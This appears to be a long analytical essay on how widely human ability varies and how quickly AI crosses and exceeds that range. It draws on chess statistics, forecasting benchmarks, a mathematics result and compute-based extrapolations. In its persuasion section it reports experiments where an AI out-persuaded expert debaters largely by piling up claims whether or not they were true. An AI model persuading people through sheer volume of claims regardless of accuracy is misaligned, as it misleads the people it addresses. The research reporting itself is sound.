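The first number, s, is sensitivity. A player with a small s notices small differences between moves. The second, c, which Regan and Haworth called competence and Regan now calls consistency, mainly governs how reliably a player avoids large errors. (The model counts a loss as smaller if one side is already well ahead, because people seem to judge it in proportion to the existing advantage.)

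Both numbers improve with rating. After smoothing, s falls from 0.168 at a rating of 1600 to 0.080 at 2700, and c rises from 0.436 to 0.513. Suppose an equal position offers only two moves. If one is half a pawn worse than the other, the model implies that a player rated 1600 chooses it 26% of the time and a player rated 2700 chooses it 17% of the time. If it is two pawns worse, the figures are 17% and 6%. In this example, the stronger player makes about a third fewer small errors and about two-thirds fewer large ones. Real blunder rates are lower because most positions offer several sound moves.

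Two players can reach the same result with different strengths. In 1979 Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first place in a tournament in Montreal. Regan estimates that Karpov had the better sensitivity and Tal the better consistency, although Tal was famous for risky attacks. The estimates are rough because each rests on only 18 games.

Regan and Haworth's figures also let us split the gap between strong and weak players into how often they depart from the engine's first choice and how much they lose on average when they do. The last column below gives the second part, which is the average loss per move divided by the share of moves that did not match the engine's first choice.

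| Rating | Moves matching the engine's first choice | Average loss per move, in pawns | Average loss on the other moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 | 0.13 |
| 2500 | 53.1% | 0.071 | 0.15 |
| 2200 | 48.3% | 0.092 | 0.18 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 | 0.21 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 | 0.24 |

Stronger chess players find the best move more often, but most of their advantage comes from making smaller mistakes when they miss it. Players rated 1600 lose 2.4 times as much per move as players rated 2700. They miss the engine's first choice 1.3 times as often, and lose 1.9 times as much when they miss it. On a logarithmic scale, the frequency of misses accounts for 30% of the gap and their size for 70%. The split is almost the same between players rated 2500 and 2700.

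The blitz data do not allow an exact split by size of error, because Jordi_Agost doesn't give the average size of a blunder. The average loss was 85.6 centipawns for players rated 800 to 899 and 29.2 for those rated 2800 to 2899, a gap of 56.4. The weaker group made 17.3 more blunders per 100 moves. If blunders were equally large in both groups, their share of the gap is

0.173 × average size of a blunder / 56.4.

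Every blunder loses more than 100 centipawns, so blunders account for at least 31% of the gap. They account for 61% if the average blunder loses 200, and 77% if it loses 250. The average is probably above 200, since leaving a knight or bishop to be captured loses about 300. If weaker players' blunders are also larger, the share is even higher.

Wojcicki's smaller sample of about 2,500 online games also suggests that large errors matter most. Blunders per game fell sharply as ratings rose, while middling mistakes stayed roughly level. But stronger players' games usually last longer. In Jordi_Agost's data, the average rose from 25 moves per player at the lowest ratings to 43 at the highest. If that was also true of Wojcicki's games, stronger players made fewer middling mistakes per move.

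In some positions only one move holds the draw, so finding an excellent move and avoiding a bad one are the same act. A commentator may call that move brilliant even though a statistician records only that the player did not blunder. Anderson and colleagues found that blunder rates fell with rating by about the same proportion whatever share of the available moves were blunders. So in absolute terms, skill prevented the most errors in the hardest positions, where only a few moves were sound.

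Excellent moves can also work by leading the opponent into mistakes. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026) describes a world championship game in which Javokhir Sindarov gave up a rook for a less valuable piece on move 13. The sharp position that followed put the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, under time pressure and threatened his king. He blundered on move 23 and lost two moves later. If moves are graded against perfect play, Sindarov gets no credit for choosing a position in which a human was likely to blunder. Some of a strong player's creativity may therefore appear in the data only as the opponent's mistakes.

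### How errors add up over a game

Small error rates compound over a game. If a player makes a serious error on 1% of moves, and errors are independent, the chance of playing 40 moves without one is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. At 2% it falls to 45%, and at 5% to 13%. If both players err on 1% of their moves, fewer than half of their 40-move games will be free of serious errors.

Errors cluster in difficult positions and when time is short, so they are not independent. Suppose half of a player's games are calm, with no errors, and the other half are difficult, with an error rate of 2%. The average error rate is still 1%, but 72% of the games now have no errors.

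Unlike a failure in the O-ring model, a mistake in chess may go unpunished. In the 2014 world championship, Carlsen blundered and lost the equivalent of about two pawns, but Viswanathan Anand immediately blundered in return. Doliner estimated the chance of such an exchange at one in 10,000 by multiplying the two players' blunder rates. This estimate is probably too low, since the conditions that lead one player to err, such as fatigue or a misleading position, often affect the other too. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026) describes another exchange of errors, when both players were very short of time. Gukesh was close to losing until Sindarov lost the advantage on move 32, and the game ended in a draw.

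Serious blunders, as Doliner defines them, cannot explain all of a strong player's superiority. According to his trend line, a player rated 600 points higher blunders half as often. Suppose the stronger player blunders on 1% of moves and the weaker on 2%, and that when only one of them gets through 40 moves without a blunder, that player wins. If they split the remaining games evenly, the stronger player scores about 61%, far below the 97% that the Elo formula predicts for a 600-point gap.

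Some of the shortfall comes from Doliner counting meaningless losses in games that were already decided. The rest must come largely from smaller errors. Losing a tenth of a pawn once makes little difference, but a player who does it repeatedly ends up in positions where sound moves are hard to find. So the best players' advantage comes mainly from losing less on ordinary moves and avoiding disasters, and a few moves of extraordinary value aren't needed to explain it.

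### No move can beat perfect play

The rules of chess make this finding almost inevitable. With perfect play, every position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move. A move can preserve that result or make it worse, but cannot improve it. Even the best move therefore gains nothing, while a single bad move can lose the game. A player in a drawn position can win only if the opponent errs.

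This limits what average centipawn loss can show about exceptional people. A player rated 2700 loses 0.056 pawns per move in Regan and Haworth's data, so a perfect player could gain only 0.056 more by that measure, less than the 0.081 gained between 1600 and 2700. Even if some players understood chess a thousand times better than others, none of their moves could gain a thousand times as much as a sound one. Chess therefore cannot show a heavy tail of good moves.

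As far as anyone knows, research has no such ceiling. A scientist who tries ten ideas has had an outstanding career if nine fail and the tenth is worth as much as a thousand ordinary papers, but a chess player who makes nine terrible moves and one perfect one has lost. In Mastroianni's terms, a chess game is close to a weak-link problem, while choosing ideas in research may be a strong-link problem.

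Some research, such as long clinical trials, resembles chess because one mistake can ruin the result. The chess data are a better guide to how people carry out such work than to how they choose what to work on.

The limit on each move also suggests a limit on ratings. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, fitted a straight line to the relation between rating and average loss:

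rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average loss in pawns.

The line reaches a rating of 3571 at zero loss. But it is based on players rated 2200 to 2700, and "zero loss" means agreement with Rybka 3, a 2008 engine that itself made mistakes. Regan, Macieja and Haworth also estimate the ceiling without using an engine. If a player rated 2800 could draw one game in 50 against a perfect opponent, he would score 1%, which corresponds to a gap of about 800 points and would put perfect play at about 3600. If he could draw only one game in 500, the ceiling would be about 4000, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

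### How far engines exceed the best humans

In August 2025 Regan listed Stockfish 16 at 3544 and two other engines within 15 points of it. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts Stockfish at about 3700. The highest human rating ever is Carlsen's 2882, which is 662 points below the first figure and about 818 below the second. Against Stockfish, Carlsen at his peak would have an expected score of 2.2% using the first rating, or 0.9% (about two draws in 100 games) using the second.

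These numbers are less precise than they look. Elo ratings can be compared only among players whose results are linked, and engines play almost entirely against other engines. With very few serious games between engines and people, no one can say how many points to add or subtract to put both on one scale. Very one-sided results would also be hard to convert into ratings. A score of 99% implies a gap of 798 points and 99.5% implies 920, so one draw in 100 games changes the estimate by more than 120 points.

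People also play worse when they have less time. Regan estimated that the quality of their moves falls by about 240 points in games with 15 minutes per player and 10 extra seconds per move, and by about 575 points with three minutes and two extra seconds. Any single figure for the engines' margin over humans therefore applies only to a particular time limit, computer and set of players.

Games in which the engine starts with less material avoid part of this problem, because the engine plays directly against a person. The engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in November 2020 after starting two pawns down, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence*. Regan, Biswas and Zhou found that in human games, a 150-point rating advantage offset a disadvantage of 0.6 to 0.7 pawns on most engines' scales. At that rate, two pawns would be worth about 430 to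 500 points. This is only a rough guide to Komodo's margin, because the conversion may not hold for such large handicaps or for games against engines.

Engines also err differently from people. Regan, Biswas and Zhou report that engines make fewer blunders even after adjusting for their greater overall strength. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) calls their skill "arguably measurably close to perfection". Anderson and colleagues were more cautious, because an engine usually cannot guarantee that its preferred move is best. It may prefer one move to another even though both lead to the same result.

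Some positions still mislead engines badly. In a "fortress", one side has extra pieces but no way to break through the other side's defence. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* gives an example in which a person can see at once that the game is a draw, because White's rooks can achieve nothing and Black can safely move his king back and forth. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the point where a player could claim a draw because 50 moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move. Leela Chess Zero, which relies more on a neural network, does no better.

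A commenter on the essay replied that such positions are rare and that developers have not made them a priority. Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it does well in many test games, and the strength gained from recognising fortresses has historically not justified the extra complexity. An engine can therefore beat every human while misjudging a position that a beginner would understand.

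## Whether the human range is narrow or wide

Chess programs took decades to improve from the level of a weak player to that of a world champion, and then went well beyond it. How long AI takes to cover the same range in other work depends partly on how much people differ in ability. If the gap between weak and excellent human performance is small, a system could go from unimpressive to better than everyone within months. If the gap is large, AI will be better than some people and worse than others for many years.

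### Yudkowsky's scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the best-known argument that the human range is narrow in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences. He wrote that we picture intelligence as a scale from the "village idiot" to Einstein because we deal only with other humans. He instead placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the low end of a scale that continued far above them. The village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and may differ only by minor genetic adjustments. A chimpanzee's brain differs much more from either, and a chimpanzee could not tell which of the two was the genius.

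Yudkowsky also thought Einstein was far below the upper limit of intelligence. Evolution shaped the human brain for hunting deer and arguing over shares of the meat, so he found it remarkable that anyone could use it for physics. Even multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes full concentration. In 2006 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein belonged far to the right on the line. Yudkowsky instead put imaginary machines there, such as a brain the size of a planet, though he admitted that examples from science fiction prove nothing.

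The argument for fast progress also assumes that steady research effort moves AI along Yudkowsky's line at a steady pace. If AI takes 50 years to reach the village idiot, and the stretch from there to Einstein is a hundredth as long, that stretch will take six months, or less if AI has begun to help with the research. Yudkowsky expected that at some point an AI would pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours.

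But two brains can be similar in design and still perform very differently. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* also distinguishes how well a mind performs from how much work it takes to build a machine that performs as well. Yudkowsky's line represents design, performance and the work required as one distance, but the conclusion about speed depends only on the work required.

### How much better the best people are

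AI Impacts argues from differences in performance that the human range is wide. On most tasks, people range from those who can do nothing at all to the world champion, with others at every level in between. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. Even in running, where everyone's body has much the same design, the best are twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. AI Impacts also cites the tenfold differences in output that Shockley found between researchers in the same laboratory.

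These ratios are larger than most of Wechsler's, partly because he needed tasks that nearly everyone could do. They also reflect training as well as ability. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the difference comes from general ability. Shockley's figures could result from modest advantages that multiply.

A feat that only the best human can achieve separates that person from everyone else, however narrow the human range is. Some people who favour a wide range point out that an average person could no more have discovered general relativity than a chimpanzee could. That is true, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. Very few men have ever cleared 2.40 metres in the high jump. If we judged jumpers only by whether they could clear that bar, we would rank an average man level with an animal that cannot jump at all, although by Wechsler's figures almost the best jumpers go only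 about twice as high as almost the worst.

Considering a whole field instead of its greatest achievements avoids this problem. Most people cannot contribute to mathematical research, even in its easier parts. This may be because the field has a minimum requirement, below which extra ability makes no visible difference, but it may also reflect schooling. A thousand years ago, hardly anyone could read or do written arithmetic, and most adults can now, with essentially the same brains.

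Comparing how quickly people and animals learn something new removes part of the effect of schooling. In an experiment from the 1960s, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn to pick the odd one out of several objects, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the fastest human learners 138. The gap between the children and the fastest humans (622 trials) is nearly as wide as the gap between the monkeys and the children (710). It is much wider as a ratio, since the fastest humans learned 5.5 times as fast as the children, who learned only 1.9 times as fast as the monkeys. Neither comparison fits the view that all humans are close together in ability and far from other animals. But this was one simple task, and the children's age probably explains much of the difference between them and the fastest learners.

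### Why mutations make the spread hard to interpret

Even a well-measured difference between people would not show how hard it is to build a better mind. AI Impacts explains this using harmful mutations. Each generation acquires new ones, and natural selection removes them only gradually, as carriers leave slightly fewer children. If each person acquires U new harmful mutations and each of these reduces the number of children by a fraction s, the population settles at the point where losses balance gains, with an average of U/s mutations per person. In the simplest model, this number has a standard deviation of √(U/s). If each mutation lowers performance by a fraction a, then

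SD of performance ≈ a × √(U/s).

With U = 1 and s = 1%, for instance, the average person carries 100 such mutations, with an SD of 10. If each one lowers performance by 1.5%, the SD of performance is about 15%, as in card sorting. These numbers are only illustrative, but the formula has no term for how hard the brain's design would be to improve, so the SD would be about 15% whether people's brains were close to the best possible or ten times worse.

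We can't conclude from large differences between people that the climb from average to brilliant is long, or from similar brains that it is short. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. AI Impacts gives the extreme example of a brain-dead person, whose brain may have nearly the same structure as a living person's. Nobody would infer from this that an AI with the abilities of a brain-dead person could easily reach those of a living one.

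Knowing what causes the differences between people would help more than knowing how large they are. For example, if people became much cleverer when their brains used more energy, that would suggest that machines would also become much cleverer if they were larger or used more power.

### How long AI took to cross the range

The history of AI gives more direct evidence of the effort required. AI Impacts collected data on how long programs took to get from one human level to another in several games. The table also includes a recent case from mathematics.

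| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | A respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | 42 years |
| Chess | Elo rating of 1300 | Elo rating of 2800 | About 40 years |
| Go | Near beginner | Most of the way to the top professionals | About 25 years |
| *Jeopardy!* (quiz) | Lower champion level | Beat a leading champion, 2011 | 2 to 3 years |
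| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% of problems, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |

At the pace shown for chess, a program would need more than 50 years to get from a beginner's rating of 800 to a champion's 2800. Programs took a long time to cross even the top of the range. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) reports that in 1968 the chess master David Levy bet against any computer defeating him over the next decade, and that he won. Garry Kasparov beat 32 chess computers in 1985, playing them all at once, but he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997.

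FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI had scored 97.6% on it. The progress in the 14 months between those dates covers only part of the human range, because a system that could solve 5% of these problems was already far better at mathematics than most people. But it covers the part that Yudkowsky and his critics disagreed about most, from a good mathematician to the best.

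The human range could be wider in mathematics than in chess, even though AI took months to cross it in mathematics and decades in chess. The time to cross the range equals its width, measured in research effort, divided by the rate at which researchers make progress. A few people with slow computers worked on early chess programs, whereas AI companies now spend many billions of dollars on models that improve at many subjects at once.

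The time AI takes to cross the human range also depends on when one starts counting. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero went from random moves to beating the best chess engine after a few hours of training, but that training followed decades of research on how to build such a program. The few hours may be the better guide to future AI if it improves mainly through longer training of a design that already works. If it needs new designs, the decades of research may be a better guide.

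In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, but added that it was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey. That would be about five years, which is far longer than weeks or hours. Some people who still favour a narrow range attribute the delay to how language models learn. They argue that models quickly reach an ordinary level by imitating the plentiful text written by ordinary people. There is much less text by geniuses, so further progress depends on other methods. On this view, a system that did not start by imitating people could cross the range much faster. This is possible, but the theory seems to have been made to fit events its supporters did not expect.

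### An estimate in computing power

In *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, LessWrong user tickybob (2025) tried to measure the human range in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of computing power. The number of neurons in the human cortex has a standard deviation (SD) of 10 to 17% of the mean. Brain volume, which roughly tracks neuron numbers, accounts for 5 to 15% of the variance in intelligence test scores. tickybob asked how much neuron numbers would have to vary to account for all of it. Variance is the square of the SD, so if neuron numbers now account for 5%, their SD would have to be 1/√0.05, or 4.47, times as large. Multiplying the higher SD of 17% by 4.47 gives an SD of 76% of the mean.

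The most able of ten billion people would lie about 6.5 SD above average, and would therefore have

1 + 0.76 × 6.5 ≈ 6

times as many "effective neurons" as an average person. A language model with six times as many parameters should also train on about six times as much text, so it needs about 36 times as much computing power. That is slightly less than the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. tickybob suggested that AI would need at most a few years to get from human level to well beyond it.

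The estimate is useful, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. Although tickybob wrote that choosing 5% hardly mattered, using 15% reduces the factor from 36 to 15, and using the lower figure for neuron numbers as well reduces it to 7. The assumption of a bell curve matters far more. With an SD of 76% of the mean, it implies that about one person in eleven has a negative number of effective neurons. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and SD avoids negative numbers, but it gives the most able person about 80 times the median number of effective neurons, which corresponds to about 6,500 times as much computing power.

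tickybob's readers questioned the bell curve too, since test designers impose it on IQ. One also objected that a language model has the same number of artificial neurons before and after training, although it can do nothing at first and a great deal afterwards. People may likewise differ mainly in how their neurons connect.

The history of chess suggests a still larger factor. Programs took 40 years to get from a rating of 1300 to 2800. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they became about a million times faster in that time, and the programs also improved. Chess programs worked very differently from brains, so this doesn't refute tickybob, but it shows how uncertain the width of the human range is when measured in computing power.

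### How much a task allows

AI can exceed the best people only as far as the task permits. A careful ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. In chess, the best engines are rated about 660 to 820 points above Carlsen's highest rating, which is less than half the gap between that rating and a beginner's.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many important tasks leave little room to outperform people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that one cannot place humans and machines on a single scale of intelligence, and that what matters is the power to change one's surroundings. People have gained enormous power since prehistoric times by using better tools, though their brains have barely changed, and they consider AI another such tool. They therefore see no useful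 sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think chess gives a misleading impression because, unlike most real tasks, it rewards rapid calculation, where human limits are most severe. In other tasks, much of the remaining error may be "irreducible", meaning it comes from chance in the events themselves, and skilled people may already be close to the limit. They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

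*AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that people often mistake a human limit for a limit of the task. Human efforts to predict protein shapes had stalled at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%, so anyone who had taken the long plateau as evidence of irreducible error would have been wrong. The essay also objects to treating people and their AI tools as one unit, since every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people. In chess, the best programs stopped benefiting from human help around 2013.

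### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later ran a large set of experiments comparing AI with some of the most persuasive people they could find. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political.

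The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to use, were each paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders also included professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

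| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The elite debaters beat random members of the public by 3.6 points, and AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6. By this measure, the gap between the best humans and AI was larger than the gap between ordinary people and the best humans, as on Yudkowsky's scale. Individuals within each group also differed little once Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. None of their 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the figure for AI.

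In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they used more facts and wrote longer messages, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited its replies to roughly the speed and length of the debaters'. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences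 in average effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the quantity of claims, whether or not they are true.

Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right that machines are much faster than people, but wrong to think speed would matter little in a task like this one. The result might be different in speech, since people talk much faster than they type and cannot listen to 294 words in an instant.

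Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their self-interest, which the experiments hardly test. Hackenburg and colleagues did run one in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21p and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7p. But people willingly give a few pence to a good cause. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test that involved giving £20 to charity.

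The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. In the donation experiment, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. AI may have surpassed the best humans at changing what people say at the end of a conversation without being able to change their minds permanently.

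### Forecasting

For forecasting, one can say more exactly what irreducible error means. Suppose an event has a true chance p and a forecaster puts it at f. If we score the forecast by the squared difference from the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the expected error is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Part of a forecast's expected error comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and only the rest depends on the forecaster. If the true chance is 70%, someone who says 80% has an expected squared error of 0.22, and a perfect forecaster has 0.21. If the best human forecasters are usually that close, AI has little room to improve on them.

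But the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster knows. With better information, a forecaster might be able to split such events into two groups, two-thirds with a 95% chance of happening and one-third with a 20% chance. The average is still 70%, but the expected error falls from 0.21 to 0.085. An AI that read every local newspaper could perhaps do this, so scores that look irreducible to human forecasters may not be for AI.

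So far, AI has drawn level with the best human forecasters. The ForecastBench project compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had earlier extrapolated that parity would come in mid-2027. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about unprecedented events.

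However, the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the firm that employs superforecasters, objects that this compares continuously improving machines with a fixed human record. The institute acknowledged that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

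The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and bots forecast the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

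AI has done somewhat better in another Metaculus contest. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville wrote that a bot was leading the summer's Metaculus Cup on 20 August and that AI held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, he had doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the result, but the leaderboard is public. In November, Alexander concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. He thinks it is not yet clear whether AI is as good at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

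Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far, but only barely. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, and in Wilson's comparison the human team was still level with the bots. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about irreducible error, the bots' scores should now stop improving relative to the professionals'. A clear lead for the bots would show that the professionals had not reached the limit of forecasting accuracy.

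*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) offers some evidence for a limit on forecasting accuracy. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, which is itself a forecast. Of the 527 human and AI forecasters tested by 11 August, none reliably did better than the price, and 442 did worse. This could mean that the price is close to the best possible forecast. But it also makes it less impressive for an AI to match superforecasters on those questions, since a program that copied the price would have done about as well as they did.

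### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has no equivalent of irreducible error, because chance does not decide whether a theorem is true. However many theorems people prove, harder ones remain. The best test of how far AI can go is therefore a problem that the best mathematicians have tried and failed to solve.

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, and it became perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved it and extended the proof to a more general version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. AI systems had first reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad 16 months earlier. If a gifted teenager and the greatest mathematicians mark two points on the human range, AI covered the distance between them in those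 16 months, with a mathematician's help at the end.

The proof shows that the problem was solvable despite 167 years of failure. It is less clear that it shows AI exceeding the best humans, because a mathematician took part and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes that a separate proof of the generalised hypothesis, made without AI, came out on the same day. If that proof holds, this is another of Merton's multiple discoveries, and at least one person or group could do without AI what the mathematician and Claude did together. Even so, AI that can match the best humans on such a problem could be far more useful than they are, because people can run many copies of it on many problems at once.

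Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because proofs can be checked, so a system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. In their more recent work with Rishi Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep growing fast and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

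They now expect AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. This could be true even if human performance is far from the limit of most tasks. An AI could prove theorems far beyond any mathematician's ability, and a hospital might still need years to change how it treats patients.

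## How far AI might exceed the best humans, judged from differences between people

Hackenburg and colleagues could measure how far AI exceeded the best human persuaders because it had already passed them. Nobody can yet do this for an AI that runs a whole research programme, so some forecasters extrapolate from differences between people. They estimate how much more the best researcher achieves than the median one, then extend that curve past the best human, assuming that AI will keep following it.

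Using differences between people to forecast how far AI might exceed the best humans takes two steps. The forecaster has to convert technical progress in AI into a distance on a scale of human ability, and then convert that distance into results. Ryan Greenblatt has mainly estimated the distance, while the AI Futures Project and Tom Davidson have done more to estimate those results.

### From computing power to standard deviations

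Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagines in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that AI has just taken over all of a company's AI research. His median guess is that better software would then raise effective compute (computing power for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) about a millionfold within a year, which is six tenfold rises.

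He suggests that each tenfold rise could give the company three times as many AI researchers, make each of them 1.25 times as fast, and improve each one's rank among human professionals 20-fold, for example from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 50th-best. To extend the scale past the best human, he imagines many copies of the Earth. An AI that already ranked first would, after another 20-fold gain, match the best engineer across 20 Earths.

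By his estimate, the company would start with 20,000 AI researchers working at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human in the field. After six tenfold rises, it would have about 20 million working at 200 times human speed. Each rise would improve their rank by a factor of 20, for a total of 20⁶, or 64 million. Since they started in tenth place, each would then be as good as the single best AI researcher across about six million Earths.

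Greenblatt prefers a version that measures ability in SDs within a profession. In this version, each tenfold rise adds about 1.2 SD, so six add 7.2 SD. The AI starts 0.5 to 1 SD below the best humans, so it ends about 6 SD above them. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 SD above the median, so the AI ends about 11 SD above the median.

The two versions start from the same point but end at very different levels of ability. On a bell curve, the best researcher on six million Earths is only about 2.5 SD better than the best on one, because the curve thins out so quickly that the same gain in rank is worth fewer SD the higher a person already ranks. A 20-fold gain in rank is worth 1.6 SD for someone who just makes the top quarter of a profession, but 0.6 SD for the best of two million people. Conversely, finding someone 11 SD above the median would take more than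 a billion trillion Earths. Greenblatt thinks human biology probably reaches its limits at 7 to 9 SD, so the end of his scale would describe an ability that no human could have.

He prefers standard deviations (SDs) because of the evidence from Go. The best Go program anyone could build now might have between a thousand and a hundred million times the effective compute of the first one to beat the best human. He thinks it would easily defeat the best player from a billion Earths, which is more than the rank version would predict for much of that range. Near the top of the human range, however, he expects the rank version to be more accurate, because the SD version predicts faster progress than AI has made there.

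The figure of 1.2 SD comes from several rough comparisons.

| Comparison | SD gained per tenfold rise in compute |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five exams | About 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 in programming and mathematics contests | About 1 |
| The Go program AlphaGo Zero during training | 2 to 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |

On the exams, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 SD on average, ranging from 0.5 SD on the SAT to 1.9 SD on calculus, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The comparison with brains starts from the finding that people whose brains are 1 SD (about 12%) larger score about 0.3 SD higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 steps of 12%, which at 0.3 SD each gives 6 SD. The figure falls to 3 SD if, as tickybob assumed, a larger model also needs proportionally more training text. Greenblatt gives this comparison little weight, partly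 because the same genes may affect both brain size and intelligence, as may ageing.

All of these figures depend on scales that express rank, and Greenblatt acknowledges that he mixes SDs among all exam candidates with SDs among professionals. The uncertainty also grows with each tenfold rise. Six rises add up to about 7 SD if each adds 1.2 SD, but 24 SD if each adds 4 SD.

As a check, he also extrapolates from AI's rate of progress. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best few, and automated research then achieves five years of ordinary progress in one. In that year, AI would advance a further two and a half times the distance from median to best. If that distance is 3 SD, the gain is 7.5 SD, close to the 7.2 above. The two years are only an illustration, though, so the agreement is not independent evidence. An advantage of this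 method is that the company could replace the two-year guess with a measurement once AI had crossed that range.

### What a standard deviation of research taste is worth

Converting a distance of 6 SD into how much more an AI would discover takes a separate estimate. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of how AI might automate its own development, provides one. Once AI does all the programming, people at an AI company would mainly contribute research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results.

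In the simulation, taste follows a lognormal distribution. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SD above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and so makes 3.7 times as much progress from the same experiments. Each SD multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3.1), or 1.53. By the formula given earlier, the top 1% of researchers have 2.9% of the total taste, about the same as the share of output produced by the top 1% of workers in complex jobs. So this forecast of extremely rapid progress assumes fairly modest differences between researchers.

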